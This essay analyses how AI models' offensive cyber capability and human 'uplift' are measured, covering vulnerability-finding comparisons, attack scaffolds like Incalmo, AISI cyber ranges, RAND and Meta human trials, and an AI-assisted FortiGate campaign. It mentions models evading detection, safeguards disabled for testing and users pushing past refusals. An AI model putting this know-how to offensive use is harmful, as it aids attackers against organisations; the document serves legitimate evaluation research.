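Newer comparisons make single discoveries look like weaker evidence. The security company Echo gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 the same search program and the same code from three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 121 separate potential issues remained after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by just one.

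The professionals in the university study had shown a similar pattern, with most flaws found by only one or two people. When software has many undiscovered flaws, each searcher finds a different few. If model A finds a flaw that model B misses, that is therefore weak evidence that B could not have found it, especially after one attempt. The flaws Anthropic showcased are weak evidence against smaller models for the same reason. AISLE has made the reverse argument, announcing on its own blog that its system found three more FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished its scan, but this doesn't show that AISLE's system is better either.

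Totals from the same code are more informative, and there the stronger models still appear to lead. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run had found 948 confirmed flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which would let an ordinary user gain more control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. The paper also reported that stronger models found more flaws. Linux is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, so conventional testing had missed many flaws.

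Cheaper models have improved enough to change the baseline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that all 50 models tested by the security company Forescout in 2026 could do basic vulnerability research, and half could build working exploits without help. A year earlier, 55 per cent of models had failed at basic vulnerability research. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which builds automated hacking tools for defenders, says that half a year earlier an open-source model would "just get lost" on a long, complex task. Mid-priced models can now finish many such tasks, and they are cheap enough for users to run repeatedly until they overtake a frontier model.

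Any comparison with smaller models therefore soon goes out of date. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 implies a shorter lag of about four months. Barry estimates that open-weight models will reach the general level of April's Mythos Preview by about October or November. However, the index averages over many tasks, and open-weight models could catch up on finding simple flaws well before they can build the most difficult exploits.

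## Separating the model from its software and computing budget

Repeated runs or a better scaffold (the software around a model) can put a cheap model ahead of an expensive one without changing either model. A score therefore measures a particular combination of model, scaffold and budget. To find out what one of them contributes, an evaluator has to vary it and hold the other two fixed.

The distinction matters because attackers get the model, the software and the computing budget in different ways. A criminal can copy a published scaffold and pay for more computing, but usually has to wait for an AI company to release a more capable model.

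### One model, with and without a software layer

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) held the model fixed and changed the scaffold. Their scaffold, also called Incalmo, is a software layer between the model and the network. The model chooses a general aim, such as moving to another machine, and Incalmo turns that aim into actions. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each and counted an attack as a success if it reached at least one important machine or file.

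With Incalmo, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. It succeeded on three with the best rival scaffold, which gave it instructions written with an expert's help and let it issue commands directly.

The researchers examined logs from some of these networks to find out what had gone wrong without the layer. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 per cent of the commands were irrelevant to the attack. Of the relevant tasks, the models carried out 6 to 41 per cent incorrectly. Incalmo reduced both problems by offering the model a short menu of sensible aims and doing the detailed work itself. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, succeeded on most of the networks with Incalmo. Singer and colleagues concluded that the layer mattered more than model size.

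Much of the skill in these attacks therefore came from the people who wrote the layer, as it did with Mirai. The parts of Incalmo that carried out the actions were ordinary programs, and language models did the same job worse. But Caldera, an attack simulator with a library of more than 1,000 actions and no language model, made no progress on the ten networks where the researchers ran it. Caldera differs from Incalmo in other ways, so its failure doesn't isolate what the model added.

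The score of 37 also depends on how well the layer suited the test. Anthropic, which took part in the research, said in June 2025 that some of Incalmo's tools were designed with the test networks in mind and that an attacker would need new ones for real networks. All the attacks used known flaws, and nobody was defending the networks.

One of the simulated networks is modelled on the 2017 Equifax break-in and has 48 databases to steal from. Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding its target machines when it used standard tools, but it took the data from all 48 databases when it used the Incalmo layer. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had succeeded on this network in two of five attempts with standard tools alone. It recognised the flaw used in the 2017 break-in and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. However, it made no meaningful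 progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks in this round of tests.

According to Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 could already plan an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry one out. Incalmo supplied that knowledge, and Sonnet 4.5 already had some of it. On this network, Sonnet 4.5 would add little for an attacker who already had Incalmo, which is free to download. It would add more for an attacker who had to build a similar layer, which Klein had called the hardest part of the 2025 espionage system. Even then, the gain may only be automation uplift, because this flaw is so well documented that ready-made exploits for it have existed for years.

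### Ten attempts instead of one

The simplest way to spend a larger budget is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success per attempt (p) is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts (k = 10) is 65 per cent, but if p is zero, the chance stays zero for any k. The two kinds of uplift differ in roughly this way. Automation increases k, which helps only when p is above zero, while a model that raises p from zero makes possible a step that repetition could not achieve.

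Evaluators never observe p directly. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, and an evaluator who stopped there might record the task as impossible for it. Evaluators would need to see 29 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was below 10 per cent, and few run a long test that often.

An average over many tasks can also hide how much repeated attempts would help. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a ten-task benchmark on average when it attempts each task once. If it has a 10 per cent chance on every task, it would solve six or seven of them with ten attempts at each. If it always solves the same task and never any of the others, it would still solve only one. Evaluators therefore need to report results for several values of k, the number of attempts at each task.

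Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the 40 Cybench tasks, with 1, 10 and 30 attempts at each. With ten attempts, the model solved 76.5 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also did better with one attempt than another older model, Claude Opus 4.1, did with ten, so a tenfold increase in attempts would not have closed the gap between those two models. Opus 4.1 may still have been able to solve some of the tasks it missed, since a model with a small chance of success on each attempt can fail ten times in a row.

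### Longer attempts

An evaluator can also use a larger computing budget to let each attempt run longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes parallel experiments by the institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its own unpublished tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, compared with the 30 that Google DeepMind had allowed earlier the same year.

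Success rates rose with the token budget for all the models, and rose more for the newer ones. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so stopping at 10 million would have made those tasks appear beyond the models' abilities.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 per cent with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds between five and six points. The first doubling takes an extra 2 million tokens, while a further doubling from 50 million would take another 50 million.

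The same 50 million tokens would also cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of solving any task in each short attempt, 25 independent attempts would raise that to 72 per cent, far better than one long attempt. If it always solved the same 5 per cent of tasks, repeated short attempts would solve no others, and one long attempt would be the better use of the tokens. An evaluator could test which case is closer to the truth by running the tasks both ways with the same token budget. The result would help identify the source of the uplift, because restarting only repeats the attempt, whereas in a long attempt the model can build on what it has learned about the target.

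AISI and Irregular found that as token budgets grew, the cost per success first fell and then rose, because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. They could not say precisely how much of the overall improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Both organizations had added software that condensed a model's earlier work so that it could continue for longer. But older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the value of a large budget depends at least partly on the model.

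### Time horizons at a fixed budget

To compare models over several years, an evaluator has to use the same budget throughout. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets it at 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold for every model. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

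In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend.

AISI could not determine how much better. Only six tasks in the collection take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

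The fixed budget makes the results comparable but understates what the models can do. The gap is probably largest for newer models, which gain more from extra tokens, so progress may have been faster than the measured trend. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

A time horizon measures how much expert labour a model can replace. Experts could do every task in the collection, so a longer time horizon means automation uplift for them, though it may mean reasoning uplift for novices.

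### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI allows larger budgets on its two earlier cyber ranges, The Last Ones (a 32-step attack on a corporate network) and Cooling Tower (a 7-step attack on an industrial control system). In both, the model starts with a foothold inside a small network that nobody is defending.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best model of early 2026 had completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model from 18 months earlier. No public model had yet completed the whole attack.

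In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10. Anthropic then gave AISI a later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and thought more tokens would probably have helped.

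Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, the later one would still have got six or more of their nine combined successes about 18 per cent of the time by luck. The average number of steps completed is a better measure, because it also counts progress in failed attempts. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that the later version had improved. A model's name is evidently not enough to identify what an evaluator tested, since developers can change a model considerably without renaming it.

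### Kimi K3 and the closed models

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the results for The Last Ones and for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

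| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Most severe kind of exploit on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 was behind on both tests, but the two gaps may be of different kinds. On The Last Ones, it succeeded in about 10 per cent of attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, which matches the strongest closed models' success rate in a single attempt. An attacker who could afford ten attempts could therefore have made up the difference by repetition, at least on an unmonitored network. The 10 per cent figure is rough, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

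Repeated attempts may not have helped Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. It scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24 per cent, but it earned those points only in the earlier stages of building an exploit and never reached the last, in which the attacker can run any code. A model with a 7 per cent chance on each of the 41 tasks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of failing them all, so Kimi K3's chance per task was probably below 7 per cent and may have been zero on most tasks. If so, the closed models could do something that Kimi K3 could not have done in any number of attempts.

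The evaluators had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measured the models' capabilities rather than how much help a criminal could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone who couldn't get past the closed models' safeguards might therefore have gained more from Kimi K3, although it was the weaker model.

### A harder range, solved at first use

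AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened range with no planted route, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, and a technical fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only a few months older, never succeeded.

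Luck and repetition can't explain a difference that large. A model would need a success rate of at least 78 per cent to have even a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, Zorz reports, which is less than AISI had already allowed on The Last Ones, so the budget was not extraordinary. With the 2.5 million tokens allowed in the time-horizon tests, though, GPT-6.2 Astra would almost certainly have failed, and the two models would have looked equally harmless on this range.

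In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, Peter Haigh called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards, but said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. It advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

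### Tests that every model passes

Other tests hardly distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports their average success on three groups of short, self-contained tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. The first row shows GPT-6 Astra only slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks, but on Zero Energy Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Irregular found larger differences between the two models in its longer scenarios than in the short tasks.

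A small difference on single steps can grow over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 94 per cent of the time would complete about 14 per cent of its attacks, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would complete about 72 per cent. The effect is weaker for real agents because they can usually retry a failed step. Long attacks can also expose failures that short tasks don't. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their earlier errors.

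Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best Cybench score rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. On the hardest of Irregular's own short tasks, the success rate was close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. These figures do not measure the models alone, because the scaffolds changed over the same period. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but does not say how much each contributed.

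GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws published in the previous three months, and the model scored 39 per cent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may simply be harder. The model may also have seen information about the older ones during training, in which case part of the original score reflected memory instead of skill. Either way, the original score could not have shown how the model would do on a flaw published last week, which a company racing to install a patch needs to know.

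David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, a security company that builds attack agents, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). The agents relied on extra training and human expertise, so the result reflects Armadin's engineering as much as the underlying model. Slater wants longer tests that also record how much effort and money an attack takes.

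### What the ranges leave out

Longer tests also have gaps. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to investigate alarms. AISI had to switch off some of Windows's built-in defences because they didn't work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. These gaps made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with the same network.

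Other omissions made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no employees for an attacker to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate. It was also small and used no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual today. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could each have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

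The missing security team matters most for repeated attempts. The formula assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker only money, but at a defended company it may also alert the defenders. Suppose a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and half of its failures alert defenders who then shut the attacker out permanently. His chance of getting in over ten attempts falls from 65 per cent to about 18 per cent, and further attempts hardly raise it. With a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, his chance would still be 75 per cent. Active defenders therefore remove much of the benefit of repeated attempts, but less of the benefit of a more capable model. Ten attempts with Kimi K3 might match one attempt with the best closed model on The Last Ones, but they probably would not against an alert security team.

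How often a model is detected therefore matters a great deal, and the newest results show the least progress in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra evaded detection in about half of Irregular's tasks, almost exactly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The NCSC also expected that defenders could detect attacks like those on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which is long enough for a team on duty to respond, but not for a small firm that doesn't check its alarms over the weekend.

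Irregular's CyScenarioBench includes some of the missing elements, such as monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived. Irregular also wants the benchmark to distinguish models that speed up capable attackers from models that enable people who could not otherwise carry out attacks. A model completing a scenario alone is only indirect evidence that it would enable such people, since a novice might give it poor instructions or stop it at the wrong moment.

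## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Researchers can test whether a model helps novices by giving it to some of them and not to others. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the two groups differ in skill, patience and experience only by luck. If one group does much better, the model is the likely reason. The group without the model also gives researchers a measured baseline, which tests of a model working alone don't have.

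Trials need to assign AI at random, because results from contests where teams choose whether to use it don't show how much it helped. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes one such contest, run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts practice attacks. Only 54 teams registered AI agents, and 33 of those were among the top 100 teams. But the strongest teams had chosen to bring agents, and they might have finished near the top without them.

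### What finishing and speed can show

A trial can record whether people finish an attack, how long they take and how far they get before they stop. Counting extra finishers as reasoning uplift and saved time as automation uplift does not separate the two, because every trial has a time limit and working faster can let someone finish who otherwise would not. Suppose a novice would need 12 hours to complete an attack by herself and the trial gives her eight. Without a model, she fails. With a model that only makes her 2.2 times as fast, she finishes in about five and a half hours, so the trial records an extra success even though the model only saved her time.

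If more people finish a task with AI than without it, that is better evidence of reasoning uplift when the people without AI got stuck early and stayed stuck. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to establish whether the model supplied missing information, sped up work the person could have done anyway, or suggested an approach the person would not have considered. Counting finishers does not distinguish between these kinds of help, so researchers would also have to look at what people asked the model and what they did with the answers.

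### RAND's trial for the UK government

AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial with people below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and others with a technical background. Half had access to AI. The participants worked on three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

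The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to ask the questions and carry out the steps themselves.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
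| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

These estimates were generally not statistically significant, meaning that differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. If the 157 people were split evenly into four groups, there would be about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. If 17 finished with AI and 10 finished without it, the difference would be 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 21 points either way. The true effect could then be anything from slightly harmful to a rise of nearly 40 points.

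The speed comparison calls for even more caution because it includes only the people who finished. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finished in each group may still differ. For instance, if AI helped some slower novices finish, they would have raised the AI group's average time, and the real time saving would be larger than the measured one.

There was no sign that the 2025 chatbots provided reasoning uplift on the harder chains. The completion rate without AI was close to zero, so it could have risen a lot, but the chatbots hardly ever made the difference between failing and completing a chain.

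Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would have helped throughout. They think AI gave people a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. That is hard to classify as either automation or reasoning uplift. A good beginners' course might have taught the same skills, in which case AI only made them more convenient to learn. But someone who keeps going with AI when they would otherwise have given up in the first hour is a new attacker, and faster scripts or cleverer exploits would not have had that effect. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

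Refusals held some participants back. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people get from models with their safeguards on. This is the right measure for ordinary subscribers, but it probably understates the help available from an open-weight model that refuses less.

### What the control group may use

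The 18-point difference also depends on which tools the control groups had. RAND's summary reports that they had no AI access but doesn't list the search engines, scanners or ready-made exploits they could use. If they had all the usual tools, the difference is what a chatbot adds to conventional hacking, but if they had only a bare machine, some of the same gain might have come from giving them a free program and a tutorial.

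Trials that compare people with and without AI differ widely in what they give the control group. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), researchers from RAND and elsewhere interviewed 16 people who had run such trials in fields including cybersecurity and biology. Some had limited their control groups to basic internet search, while others had provided human experts or alternative software. Results from trials with such different control groups aren't comparable, even if the percentages are the same.

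An older trial at Meta had a clearer baseline. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested the company's Llama 3 405B with 62 employees, 31 of them experienced hackers and 31 technical staff without hacking experience. Each person spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a second machine using a search engine and the model. Both times, their computer already had hacking software installed, so any improvement would have come on top of conventional tools.

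Meta divided each attack into four phases, and a reviewer checked the records to confirm which ones people had completed. Out of a possible 124 phases, the 31 novices completed 32 without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22 per cent. If the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model, a difference that chance could also easily produce.

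A more basic flaw in the design was that everyone used the model in the second hour, a few minutes after practising on the first machine. Meta randomised which machine came first, but not whether people started with AI, so practice alone could explain the seven extra phases among 31 people. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't tell from their data whether the model helped. The RAND trial avoided the problem by comparing people who had AI with other people who didn't.

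Meta also surveyed the participants, and 22 of the 31 novices felt they had learned faster with the model. Yet across all participants, opinions of the model were almost unrelated to the time saved. An evaluator who relied on the survey alone would have reported a clear benefit.

### Code for people who can't write it

One newer trial, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, did find a statistically significant effect. It studied "script kiddies", attackers with little skill who rely on other people's programs. 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71).

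The effect is less certain than that range suggests. When Che and colleagues calculated it for each of the eight tasks separately and combined the results, an attempt with the code had a 59 per cent chance of going further than one without, with a range of 46 to 72 per cent. That range includes 50 per cent, which would mean the code had no effect.

The choice of baseline is particularly important for script kiddies, because they usually use programs that other people wrote. If a suitable program is already available, a model that writes another saves them a search. The participants with only the internet could presumably have looked for such programs, but they still made less progress than those with AI. This suggests that finding the right code and getting it to work was a real obstacle, though a better-organised download site might also have removed it.

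Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since a person who scores badly on one task through bad luck will tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

RAND's trial and the script-kiddie study both suggest that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, but contests have suggested the reverse. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did considerably better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The organiser, Hack The Box, called this the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind,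 but teams chose whether to enter with agents, so it has the same weakness as the contest with 54 AI teams.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests why skill might matter. Many teams in the study planned to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks under pressure. Experts gave it detailed technical instructions and got better results. Novices wrote poor prompts, which led to errors and failures, and some resorted to "answer shopping", repeating a request hoping for a better reply. A few people with little or no experience did use the AI to learn as they went.

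The two patterns are compatible if the tasks differ in difficulty. An expert needs no help with an easy attack and a novice needs only a little, but on a hard attack the model may need an expert to direct it. RAND's results only partly fit this explanation, because its technical participants could not finish the harder chains with AI either. Skill in directing the model also matters less if the model can plan the whole attack itself.

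### Why so many results are inconclusive

Human trials are expensive, so they tend to be small. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using AI on harmful tasks, mostly in biology, with only Meta's about hacking. They argue that a trial should have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. The illustration has 39 novices in each group, but detecting a true rise of 18 points that reliably would take about 175 in each, more people than RAND had in its whole trial.

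One suggested example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement in the completion rate. That figure may suit a hard task, but it can't work on an easy one. If a quarter of the control group finishes, even a model that helped everyone finish would be only a fourfold improvement.

A small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that AI makes no difference. To support a claim of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. If a 20-point rise in successful attacks were large enough to matter, the illustrative trial would fail this test, because the range of effects its data allow extends to nearly 40 points.

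Participants in the control group can also cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones, which makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the uplift. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where patients usually can't get the drug unless the researchers supply it. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested restricted laptops, monitoring and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to cheating.

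Participants also know whether they have AI, and some may try harder because they expect it to help. Researchers running a drug trial would use a placebo to remove this effect, but it may be right to count it in a study of attackers, because a real criminal with a chatbot would also know he had one. Some of RAND's onboarding uplift could come from this extra effort.

Researchers can't recruit real criminals, and volunteers who get stuck may give up sooner than criminals who expect money. Researchers also can't let participants attack a real company, so they need a harmless but realistic substitute. One interviewee who was running a cybersecurity study said, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how well results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones, but the minimum predictive strength they give as an example would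 leave three-quarters of the variation between results unexplained.

A trial also covers only the methods of attack its designers chose. If AI doesn't help people break into a practice network, it may still help them trick an employee into giving them access.

Even the model can change during a trial. The same interviewee said that a model had started refusing far more requests after an update, and that the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. In a long study, such as RAND's, which lasted about five months, early and late participants may in effect be using different models.

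### Trials that newer models overtake

RAND's result was soon out of date. In June 2026, four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Most of the trial's participants had failed the harder ones after eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

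RAND changed the model and the software around it at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target, which makes its result look somewhat better than it was. Neither problem explains away the improvement from almost no successes to success on every challenge.

The follow-up supplies something the first trial lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and they define a second ratio, for synergy:

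S = HAI / max(H, AI)

H is the performance of people alone, AI is the performance of the model alone, and HAI is the performance of the two together. S is above 1 only if people and the model together do better than either does alone. On the harder chains, H was near zero, and so was HAI when people used the 2025 chatbots. If a novice now contributes only the decision to attack and hands the challenge to an agent that always solves it, HAI and AI are both 1. S is then exactly 1, but the uplift ratio HAI / H is very large because H is near zero.

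For a novice, this is good evidence of reasoning uplift, because eight hours with a chatbot had not been enough. But it is not a trial, since researchers typed the prompts and RAND ran no new control group. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing Claude Code would still put off some non-technical users, but they expect that barrier to fall quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain how to install it.

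The models in the follow-up are also dated. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range by December 2026.

Biology offers a close parallel. A 2025 laboratory study found that AI gave novices little benefit, and one explanation was that they lacked hands-on skill that written advice can't convey. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice had often been wrong. Models from 2026 did better on the same points. The original result therefore reflected the faults of particular models as well as a lasting limit on what novices could do with help.

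Since nobody can repeat a large trial for every new model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, with a formula fitted to earlier trials:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight estimated for that benchmark from the earlier trials. Researchers would then save human trials for spot checks and for models with alarming predicted uplift. The idea is sensible, but researchers have little data for estimating the weights, because there have so far been only a few hacking trials and most found effects indistinguishable from zero. A formula fitted to trials of people consulting chatbots would probably also underestimate what the same people could do by handing the job to an agent.

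### One person, one target

These trials measure how far a person gets with one target at a time, so they can't measure volume uplift, the increase in the number of attacks. The times they record give only a rough idea of it. For example, a novice who needs five hours per target without AI can attack eight in a 40-hour week. With RAND's 2.2-fold speedup, he could attack about 17 if time were his only limit and every target were equally suitable.

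An agent can work on one attack while the attacker attends to others, so the length of each attack no longer limits how many he can carry out in a working day. If each target takes the agent an hour but needs only five minutes of the novice's attention, he can run many attacks at once and get through 480 targets in a 40-hour week. A trial with one target would record a success in an hour, whether he could attack one target or 480 that week. It would show that the agent had enabled him to attack, but would not measure most of the harm he could do.

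A trial also cannot measure how many more people would take up hacking if AI made it easier. RAND recruited its participants to attempt attacks, so its finding that novices were more likely to get past the first questions with AI applies only to people who had already agreed to try.

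## What recorded attacks show about scale and new skill

Records of real attacks have a realism that trials lack, because criminals choose their own methods, expect to make money and face defenders who don't know they are coming. But these records have no control group. Two campaigns against FortiGate firewalls in 2026 show how much the lack of a control group matters. These Fortinet devices guard the edge of an organisation's network and often let employees log in from outside.

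### Two campaigns against one make of firewall

The earlier campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by Amazon's own investigators, a Russian-speaking criminal or very small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

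The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write his programs, plan his attacks and suggest what to do next. Once, he gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach machines he couldn't get into. Amazon's investigators thought that so much custom software would normally indicate a well-funded team of developers. The software failed whenever conditions were unusual.

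He took complete password databases from several organisations and targeted their backups, as ransomware gangs often do before they encrypt files. But he largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. His notes describe systems that were already patched and flaws that did not apply to the machines he was attacking. The models gave him accurate commands, but when one failed he could not work out why or think of another approach, so he moved on to an easier victim. Amazon concluded that his advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

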